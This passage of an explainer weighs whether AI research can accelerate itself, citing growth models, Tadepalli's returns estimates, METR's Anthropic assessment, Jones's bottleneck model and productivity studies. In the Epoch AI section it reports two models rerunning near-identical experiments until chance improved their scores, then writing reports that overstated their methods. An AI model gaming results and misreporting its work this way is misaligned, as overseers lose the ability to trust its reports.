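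This result also depends on how design skill turns into progress. In Felten's formula, each unit of skill adds a fixed amount of intelligence a year, but chips and software often improve by percentages. Suppose intelligence starts at 10 and design skill is its base-10 logarithm, so skill starts at 1. In the first row of the table, each unit of skill adds 10 points a year. In the second, each unit doubles intelligence once a year.

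| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill adds points | 10 | 20 | 33 | 48 | 65 | 83 |
| Skill brings doublings | 10 | 20 | 49 | 159 | 733 | 5,341 |

Both rows use Felten's logarithm, yet one shows nearly linear growth and the other shows growth that is faster than exponential. Actual growth may fall between the two, since the same amount of research tends to bring smaller percentage gains as a technology advances. Researchers need data to find out how much smaller, and the analogy with chess doesn't provide any.

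In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth could stay fast for long enough to produce an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and questions only what happens next. Most models of an intelligence explosion assume growth that approaches infinity as a fixed date nears. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such claims need extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. A famous 1960 model of world population implied that the number of people would become infinite by 2026 if growth continued on the same path.

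He also expects ideas in AI research to get harder to find, as they have in other fields. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Drug companies won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but for less than one in the 2000s.

These examples put a fair burden of proof on anyone who predicts growth through many orders of magnitude. They are weaker evidence about whether the loop in AI research can start to accelerate, because better AI systems add to the workforce that develops AI, whereas new drugs don't add to the workforce that develops drugs. AI progress can therefore speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if the workforce grows fast enough to compensate.

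### The threshold of one

Whether it does depends on the returns to research, meaning the number of times a technology's level doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Here the technology is AI software, and its level is the amount of research AI systems can do on a fixed stock of chips.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and call the returns r. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before, but the AI workforce is now 2^r times as large. Each doubling therefore takes 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), times as long as the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. The table shows what happens when r is above or below 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

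| Doubling of cumulative effort | Months needed if r = 0.7 | Months needed if r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 14.8 | 9.7 |
| Third | 18.2 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 22.4 | 6.4 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 5.2 |

At 0.7, AI keeps improving without limit but ever more slowly. At 1.3, the doubling times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into 64 months. Real systems would reach some physical limit first, so the calculation shows only that progress accelerates until something outside the formula stops it.

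The fifth doubling takes 16 times as much work as the first in both columns. An intelligence explosion can therefore happen despite diminishing returns to research effort, if they aren't too steep. Chips had returns of about 5, well above the threshold, but doubling chip density did not double the number of engineers in the industry, so the feedback loop did not close.

This r describes the effect of more research labour. Like the records of chips and crops, it doesn't measure how much more a cleverer researcher would discover.

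### Why one threshold may not be enough

The calculation assumes that AI systems can do every research task. Tadepalli drops that assumption by separating capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed.

Efficiency alone isn't enough because people still have to do the remaining tasks. Suppose 100 people divide their time equally among 100 tasks, all necessary in fixed proportions. If AI takes over 50 tasks, people can put twice as much effort into the other 50, so the pace of research can at most double, however fast the AI works. If AI takes over 90, the pace can rise at most tenfold. Tadepalli's main estimate assumes that extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another, which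 raises these limits but does not remove them.

Improving capability alone fails for another reason. It lets AI take on more tasks but doesn't increase the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run. If the laboratory's chips can run 1,000, it can assign 20 to each of 50 tasks but only 10 to each of 100. Ideas also keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the returns on both sides exceed one.

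To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli divides the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort. He uses logarithmic rates, on which 0.69 means doubling every year:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

In ordinary terms, efficiency multiplied by about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading companies multiplied by about 2.4.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and then asks how working time is spread across tasks of different lengths. The formula for the capability returns is

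(k × s × h) / ((1 − σ) × g)

- h is the growth rate of the time horizon, 1.93, which means doubling every 131 days.
- s is the share of that growth due to better software rather than more computing power, 0.46.
- k describes how quickly the amount of remaining work falls as the horizon lengthens. At 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before.
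- σ measures how easily one research task can make up for another, 0.61.
- g is the growth rate of research effort, 0.86.

With unrounded inputs, this comes to 3.45, so doubling cumulative research raises the limit set by the remaining human tasks about elevenfold. Actual research rises by less, because the AI workforce must grow before it can approach that limit.

All six inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew values for them at random 200,000 times.

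| | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both together | | | 49% |

Capability alone cleared the threshold in 37 per cent of the simulations, efficiency alone in 7 per cent, and neither in another 7 per cent. Both cleared it in the other 49 per cent. The simulations drew values from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. He therefore warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

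### How firm is the estimate?

The estimated returns on efficiency are so close to the threshold that the result depends on which data are used. Tadepalli's preferred source tracks the fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, and implies returns of 1.36. Another source, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, implies about 0.1. Self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

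The estimate for capability is further from the threshold but rests on little evidence about long tasks. Only 15 of the tasks used to estimate k took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. If Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, k falls to 0.52 and the capability returns fall to about 1.4.

Earlier researchers estimated something close to the efficiency returns. Tadepalli compares his result with theirs.

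| Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Several fields | | 1 to 4 |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the ranges include 1, so the evidence as a whole doesn't show which side of that threshold AI research is on. Only the chess figure has a central estimate below 1.

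Tadepalli's model includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but its largest omission is the computing power they would use for experiments and for training new models. If experiments count as part of research effort, that effort has grown at a rate of about 1.15 instead of 0.86, and the efficiency returns fall to 0.8. Researchers disagree about how much clever planning can replace experiments. Tadepalli cites a study in which labour and computing power replaced each other easily when the analysis included all research computing, but not at all when it included only experiments at the largest scale.

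The model also barely accounts for greater intelligence. It treats an AI system that chooses research directions better than any person as only more efficient at that task, as if it did ordinary work at lower cost. *Intermediate Superintelligence* explains why the advantage could be larger. A weaker programmer might make a plan with twice as many steps and take twice as long over each, so the project takes four times as long. In AI research, the essay suggests, a superintelligent system might be anywhere from three to a thousand times as productive as people, depending on how often people miss breakthroughs that their existing data would support. Hardware would still limit how many experiments it could run.

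### Acceleration at Anthropic

Tadepalli infers the strength of the loop from growth rates, whereas METR studied how research at one company had changed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews. Its main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

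Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

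METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If so, AI on its own multiplied the pace by roughly 1.8. This is the best direct evidence that the loop already has a substantial effect, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

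A doubled pace is compatible with returns above or below one. For instance, the doubling might come mostly from faster programming, and that gain would run out once programming took almost no time. Staff and computing power have also grown, whereas Tadepalli's threshold concerns what would happen if both stayed fixed. The returns determine whether the acceleration compounds. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if it does compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

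A single figure also can't show how returns change with ability. Suppose Anthropic released three models, equally spaced on a sound measure of ability. If the models raised the pace of research to 1.2, 1.5 and then 2 times its old level, each step would add more than the last. If they raised it to 1.6, 1.85 and then 2 times, each would add less. Someone who measured the pace only after the third model would find a doubling in both cases.

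*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR looked for bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration and found none, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. The finding is evidence against a sharp fall in returns at the present level of AI. It is weaker evidence about systems several generations ahead, which may exhaust the easy improvements or have to wait for experiments.

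### Reinventing a human discovery

Epoch AI tested whether AI systems could produce a research advance from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper on that method, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access.

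On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results after similar training times, the figure fell to 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and wrote reports that made their methods look more useful and original than they were. People therefore had to check everything, which uses up some of the time AI saves.

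Newer models that already knew about the human method still did not match its performance. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Thinking of the method and implementing it were therefore both obstacles.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies a similar weakness in most tests of AI research, which use narrow tasks with easily checked answers. In its two case studies, AI agents did all the engineering for open-ended questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

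These failures are consistent with METR's results, because an AI system can save researchers a lot of programming time without being able to invent a training method. Similarly, capability in Tadepalli's model can rise while people still have to do the hardest tasks. Epoch AI's test also sets a high standard, because it compares the models with a human project chosen after it had succeeded. Many human teams with the same budget might also have found nothing, but the test didn't include a group of human teams for comparison.

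Epoch AI's results also don't show whether returns diminish, because they come from two models and one invention. Owen and Bye plan to expand the test and repeat it. A larger test could compare three models across many inventions, using models that are equally spaced on an unrelated test of ability and giving each the same computing budget. Average scores of 5, 15 and 40 per cent would indicate rising returns, while 5, 15 and 20 per cent would indicate diminishing returns.

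## Bottlenecks between ability and real-world results

An AI system may design a biology experiment in an hour, but the laboratory must then wait a month for the cells to grow. A system that designed the same experiment in a second would save almost no time. Cell growth is a bottleneck here, an input that limits the overall result because other inputs can't easily replace it. A severe bottleneck can make greater ability look useless even when ability is far from any limit.

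In the essay that Marginal Revolution excerpted, Amodei proposed asking of any task how much being smarter helps, and on what timescale. An online simulator, *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, lists the five limiting factors he identified:

- Experiments take time, however clever the person or machine that designed them.
- Some problems need data that nobody has collected yet.
- Some systems are too complex to predict or control well.
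- People may resist a change, or may have to stay involved in the work.
- The laws of physics set absolute limits.

The limits set by physics are permanent, and those set by some complex systems may be too. But people can collect more data, build faster instruments and change rules, so the return to intelligence on the same task may be low over one year and much higher over ten.

### A formula for research

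Jones built a model of research to address Amodei's question quantitatively. Its three main quantities are the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive machines are at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks, which he calls θ (theta).

In the model, progress is a kind of average of the output on every task, and θ determines which kind. If θ is 1, it is the ordinary average, so a surplus on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, as with research teams. If two equally important tasks each start with an output of 1 and the output of one rises without limit, the ordinary average also rises without limit, but the harmonic mean never exceeds 2.

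American and OECD figures suggest that about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Suppose that all of this third pays for tasks done by machines, that θ is −1, and that the laboratory always divides a fixed budget in the best way. If machines become m times as productive at the tasks they already do, the pace of research rises by a factor of

1 / (2/3 + 1/(3√m))²

The 2/3 is the share of spending that goes to people, and it stays in the formula however good the machines become. A tenfold improvement in machines makes research about 1.7 times as fast, a hundredfold improvement about 2.0 times as fast, and an infinite improvement 2.25 times as fast.

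The limit of 2.25 is the product of two equal speedups. If machine tasks took no effort, research would go 1.5 times as fast with the same staff. The laboratory could then spend the machine budget on hiring 50% more people, which would speed up research by another factor of 1.5.

Machines can also take over tasks that people do now. The table shows how many times faster research becomes, assuming that machines start with half of all research tasks.

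| Productivity of machines | People keep all their tasks | Machines take over half of them | Machines take over 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 times higher | 1.7 | 4.1 | 14 |
| 100 times higher | 2.0 | 6.8 | 59 |
| Unlimited | 2.25 | 9 | 225 |

The pace of research doubles if machines become a hundred times better at their present tasks, or if they take on 90 per cent of human tasks without getting any better. The two changes together make research 59 times as fast, because highly productive machines speed up research far more when few human tasks remain to slow it down.

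Jones uses the model to work out what would make research ten times as fast. If machines took over less than roughly half of the human tasks, no level of machine productivity would be enough. If they took over 60 per cent, they would need to become about a hundred times as productive, and if they took over 80 per cent, about ten times.

AI cannot replace all the equipment in a laboratory, such as microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, it speeds up research 1.44 times even if it is infinitely productive. That would still matter a great deal over a long period. Productivity growth of 1.8 per cent a year multiplies living standards about 15 times in 150 years. Growth 1.44 times as fast, or 2.6 per cent a year, multiplies them almost 50 times.

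Returns diminish in this model because it assumes that θ is below zero, which means each further improvement in machines adds a smaller percentage to the pace of research. The model therefore can't be evidence that returns diminish, but it does show how quickly they would diminish for a given θ. It also measures machines by their output and cost on each task, so a machine that does the same work at half the price has the same effect as one that does twice the work for the same price. This means the model describes the third link, from task performance to outcomes, but not how much a more intelligent system improves its performance on each task.

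### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The limit depends heavily on θ. With a third of spending on machines and no new automation, infinitely productive machines would speed up research 3.4 times if θ is −0.5, 2.25 times if it is −1, and 1.7 times if it is −3.

Researchers estimate θ by varying the inputs to a project and seeing how the result changes. If improving only the strongest input does little, θ is low. Ahmadpoor and Jones compared research teams whose members differed in strength and found a θ close to −1 in the typical field. Using the same value for machines assumes that a weak task holds back a project as much as a weak colleague holds back a team.

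Jones offers two quicker checks. If failure at one task ruins the whole project, as it can in rocket design, θ must be zero or lower. If one important task has become much faster but the field as a whole has not, as with regressions in economics, θ is probably well below zero. Amdahl's law is an exact case from computer engineering, in which the speed of a whole system is the weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts.

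A direct experiment would give research groups different amounts of AI help with one task at a time and measure how much more each group finished. Researchers also need to know what share of tasks AI can do. Jones suggests using tests such as PaperBench, which divides the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best AI system in the original 2025 study scored 21 per cent. Current systems may do far better, and replicating a paper doesn't involve choosing what to study.

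Values for research may not apply to particular kinds of work. METR (2026) used a similar formula to ask how much more value researchers create when they produce eight times as much code, and noted that the answer depends on how much code matters compared with thinking, writing and experiments.

Bottlenecks can also occur at more than one level. Even if AI made software research a hundred times as fast, people would still need housing, food and medical care, and slow progress in those areas would hold back the whole economy's growth.

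### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply similar reasoning to all production. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people can do remotely, and a physical sector, whose work requires bodies, machines or presence. A surgeon's work counts as physical even though it takes a great deal of thought. If physical output stays fixed, adding intelligence raises total output by less and less until total output levels off, which they call intelligence saturation.

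In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball player with an infinitely intelligent brain. The player would predict every ball as well as possible but still miss some, because an arm can move only so fast.

The result depends on the assumption that physical and intelligent inputs are complements, meaning that each is of little use without more of the other. If they were good enough substitutes, output could keep growing as AI expanded, even if physical production stayed fixed. Kording and Marinescu took their figure for how easily one replaces the other from estimates of how easily machines replace labour in manufacturing, rather than measuring it directly.

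Neither the Swedish earnings plateau nor the decline in research productivity measures the return to greater ability, though they also cite both as evidence that intelligence has falling returns.

A reader of Kording's article raised a stronger objection. If poor control software is the main limit on robots, better AI would also expand the physical sector instead of leaving its output fixed, and the economy would saturate much later or not at all. The objection is weaker for products that depend on land, energy or a patient's recovery time.

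### From code to finished software

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves a record at every stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

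The tools came in three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents edit files while the programmer watches, and autonomous agents carry out a whole task alone. The table shows how much each generation added to a developer's output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to the main program, and a release is a version published for users.

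| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

With all three tools, commits rose by about 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. The figure for releases may be slightly low, because Demirer and colleagues count the effect of autonomous agents as zero, since these agents cannot publish releases themselves. It is also less certain than the other figures, because few developers had published releases before adopting the tools. Developers often adopt a tool just before a busy period, which could inflate all the figures. This bias is probably small compared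 with the 109 per cent increase for interactive agents, since adopters of Docker, a popular tool without AI, made 23 per cent more commits in the long run.

Demirer and colleagues use a formula to explain the pattern. In it, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. At 0, the two inputs would have to be used in fixed proportions, and above 1, plenty of one could make up for a shortage of the other. An elasticity of 0.25 corresponds to a θ of −3 in Jones's terms, which is a severe bottleneck.

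Under these estimates, the extra code from autocomplete should raise releases by about 9.1 per cent, while unlimited code would raise them by only 9.5 per cent. A tool that helped only with writing code could therefore have raised releases little further after 2022, however good its code became. Agents raised releases further because they also help with later stages. The estimates are rough because they rely on two numbers that were fitted to the autocomplete results and assumed to be the same at every stage.

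Publishing more software does not guarantee that people use more of it. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79 to 86 per cent. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people have no more time to find and try them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Users may also take longer than three months to discover a good app.

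### A company that moved its bottleneck

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the monthly average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 per active developer.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. By comparing developers who used AI with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46 at the level of use reached by April. The rest of the doubling occurred among all developers at once, perhaps because of company-wide AI tools or for unrelated reasons. Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

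Pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The company responded by using AI for reviews as well. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent.

Greater use of AI thus eased a bottleneck that AI had created. Whether this caused harm is less clear. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but He and colleagues note that this measure would miss many defects and any long-term difficulty in maintaining the code. They also warn that a company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects probably gained more than most would. AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022 and by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish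 from zero.

The two studies reached different conclusions about the value of better models. Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted the programming agent Claude Code soon after its launch. These users' gains rose sharply when the more capable model Opus 4.5 came out, while those of early autocomplete users, whose model had not changed, did not. The study by He and colleagues found that AI users' output grew with accumulated use, with no clear extra gain after any of three model releases. But only 36 developers at the company still worked without AI after the last release, so the comparison could easily have missed an effect. Neither study assigned models at random, which would be the surest way to separate the effect of better models from that of more practice.

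### Randomly assigned models

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Yale economist Ali Merali randomly assigned 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or no model, and had them complete 1,800 tasks. Using a model trained with ten times as much computing power made them 12.3 per cent faster, improved their grades by 0.18 standard deviations and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1 per cent. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

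In a second experiment (Merali, 2025), more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers each worked with one of 13 AI models. Each year of AI progress reduced the time a task took by 8 per cent. Increased computing power accounted for 56 per cent of the gain and better algorithms for the rest. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI productivity improvements* (2026), the gains were much larger for analytical tasks than for tasks that required the AI to use tools.

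Whether an 8 per cent annual reduction in task time counts as a diminishing return depends on the unit. A task that initially takes 100 minutes takes 92 after one year and 84.6 after two, so each year saves fewer minutes than the last. But the number of tasks a worker finishes in an hour rises by 8.7 per cent of its original level in the first year and 9.5 per cent in the second. Since the experiments relate output to computing power or time, they don't show how much each equal increase in ability adds to output.

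A worker also has to read the task, give the model instructions and check its answer, and a better model may not shorten any of these steps. The yearly gain could therefore be modest because of the time people spend on them, even if the models were improving quickly.

Tests with fixed tasks leave out work that people attempt only when they have a better model. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a study of developers at 500 companies that used the programming tool Cursor, in which better models led people to use AI more. Demirer and colleagues report that after two strong models appeared in late 2025, developers sent Cursor's agents 44 per cent more messages a week, with the increase concentrated in complex tasks. But messages measure demand, and Cursor sells the tool, so the study doesn't establish how much more the developers achieved.

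Marginal Revolution quotes Merali's projection that continued progress could raise American productivity by about 20 per cent over a decade. Anthropic reached almost the same total, 1.8 per cent a year for ten years, by adding up the time its models save on individual tasks. Anthropic assumed no future improvement in AI, but warned that its estimate would be too high if tasks with small time savings became bottlenecks, which it thought could happen.

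### Telling a bottleneck from diminishing returns to ability

A bottleneck lowers the marginal return to intelligence, because that return is the gain from adding intelligence while other inputs stay fixed. But forecasters need to know whether more of another input would restore that return. The most direct test is to supply more of that input, as with the extra nurses in the hospital trial.

A hypothetical laboratory uses AI to choose new battery materials to test and has equipment for 100 tests a year. It tries three AI systems of increasing ability, then buys enough equipment for 400 tests a year and tries all three again. The table shows how many useful materials it finds in each case.

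| | Weak system | Middling system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tests | 10 | 14 | 15 |
| 400 tests, if testing was the bottleneck | 12 | 30 | 60 |
| 400 tests, if greater ability adds little | 40 | 56 | 60 |

Extra equipment improves the strong system's results equally whether testing was the bottleneck or all three systems choose about equally well, so only a comparison with the weaker systems can distinguish the two cases. If testing was the bottleneck, the strong system had good candidates that it could not test, and its lead over the middling system grows from 7 per cent to 100. If the systems choose about equally well, the lead stays at 7 per cent.

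An easier test is to wait and measure the results again. Companies invested heavily in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but productivity rose only where firms also reorganized their work and trained their staff, according to He and colleagues. Their own company needed ten months to approach its target, and measuring only in the first month would have suggested that AI did very little.

Researchers who use this test should keep the AI system the same, or they may mistake the effect of a newer model for the end of a delay. They also need to state in advance the date by which they expect gains to appear. Otherwise they could answer any disappointing result by saying that the gains are still coming, and no evidence could refute that claim.

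Comparing fields makes it possible to test for bottlenecks without waiting. Jones expects very capable AI to speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much less in drug development or particle physics. If people were already close to the limit of useful intelligence, mathematics should have gained little too. Instead, it progressed rapidly in 2026 while national productivity grew at close to its usual rate. This pattern fits bottlenecks better than a general limit on useful intelligence.

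That comparison is flawed because AI may be better at mathematics than at biology for a different reason, which is that computers can check its proofs during training. A fairer test would compare AI's performance on biological questions that require only existing data with its performance on similar questions that require new experiments. If stronger systems did better than weaker ones on the first kind but not the second, experiments would be the likely bottleneck.

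### Ways round, and the case for copies

Amodei thinks that other factors will severely limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but that greater intelligence will gradually make it possible to work around them, though never around the laws of physics. For example, a biologist who can't make cells grow faster might choose a faster-growing species, run a thousand cultures at once, or find an answer in data others have already collected.

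In Jones's model, a laboratory gets round a bottleneck when a machine takes over a human task or the project no longer needs that task. This moves the laboratory to a different column of the table, where the limit is much higher. The model treats the share of automated tasks as given, so it leaves out how more intelligent machines might raise that share. Anyone who uses the model to set a firm limit on what intelligence can do has to argue separately that certain tasks will stay with people. Writing up the results is unlikely to be one of them, but clinical trials plausibly could be, because regulators want to see what a drug does in human bodies.

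Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that machines could transform the economy even if they never think much better than the best people, because their owners can copy them. A country cannot quickly increase its number of able people, but it can build more data centres and robots by reinvesting part of its output. Each person could then direct a growing number of machines.

Smith also thinks machines could collect practical knowledge that no single person has. Chinese companies refine rare earths cheaply because their workers have built up small chemical tricks over four decades. An American refinery could record its employees' work with cameras and sensors, let AI suggest hundreds of small changes, and keep the ones that work. He says speed and the capacity to handle data matter more for this than raw intelligence.

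His most speculative suggestion is that some parts of nature follow "cloud laws", regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp or explain. Language may be an example, since AI models use it fluently even though linguists never managed to write down all its rules. If turbulence or economies work the same way, machines could learn to control them without anyone understanding how. But many people would call finding such patterns intelligence, in which case this would be an example of high returns to intelligence rather than an alternative to them.

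Running more copies of an AI system does not necessarily remove bottlenecks. In Jones's model, a million copies, a faster machine and a cleverer one all have the same effect if they produce the same output on the same tasks at the same cost. Unlimited copies would speed up research only 2.25 times if they took over none of the tasks people now do. Jones argues that Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would not make research ten times as fast if people still had to do more than half of their present tasks.

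Smith's argument is strongest where workers are scarce, as in a refinery with thousands of small adjustments to try, and weakest where everyone is waiting for the same slow experiment. To test whether quantity or quality helps more, a company could spend equal amounts on many copies of a weaker model and a few copies of a stronger one, then set both groups to work on the same refinery. If the many copies cut costs further, quantity would be worth more than quality there. If neither group improved on what a single weak copy achieved, the company should look for a bottleneck before it buys more of either.
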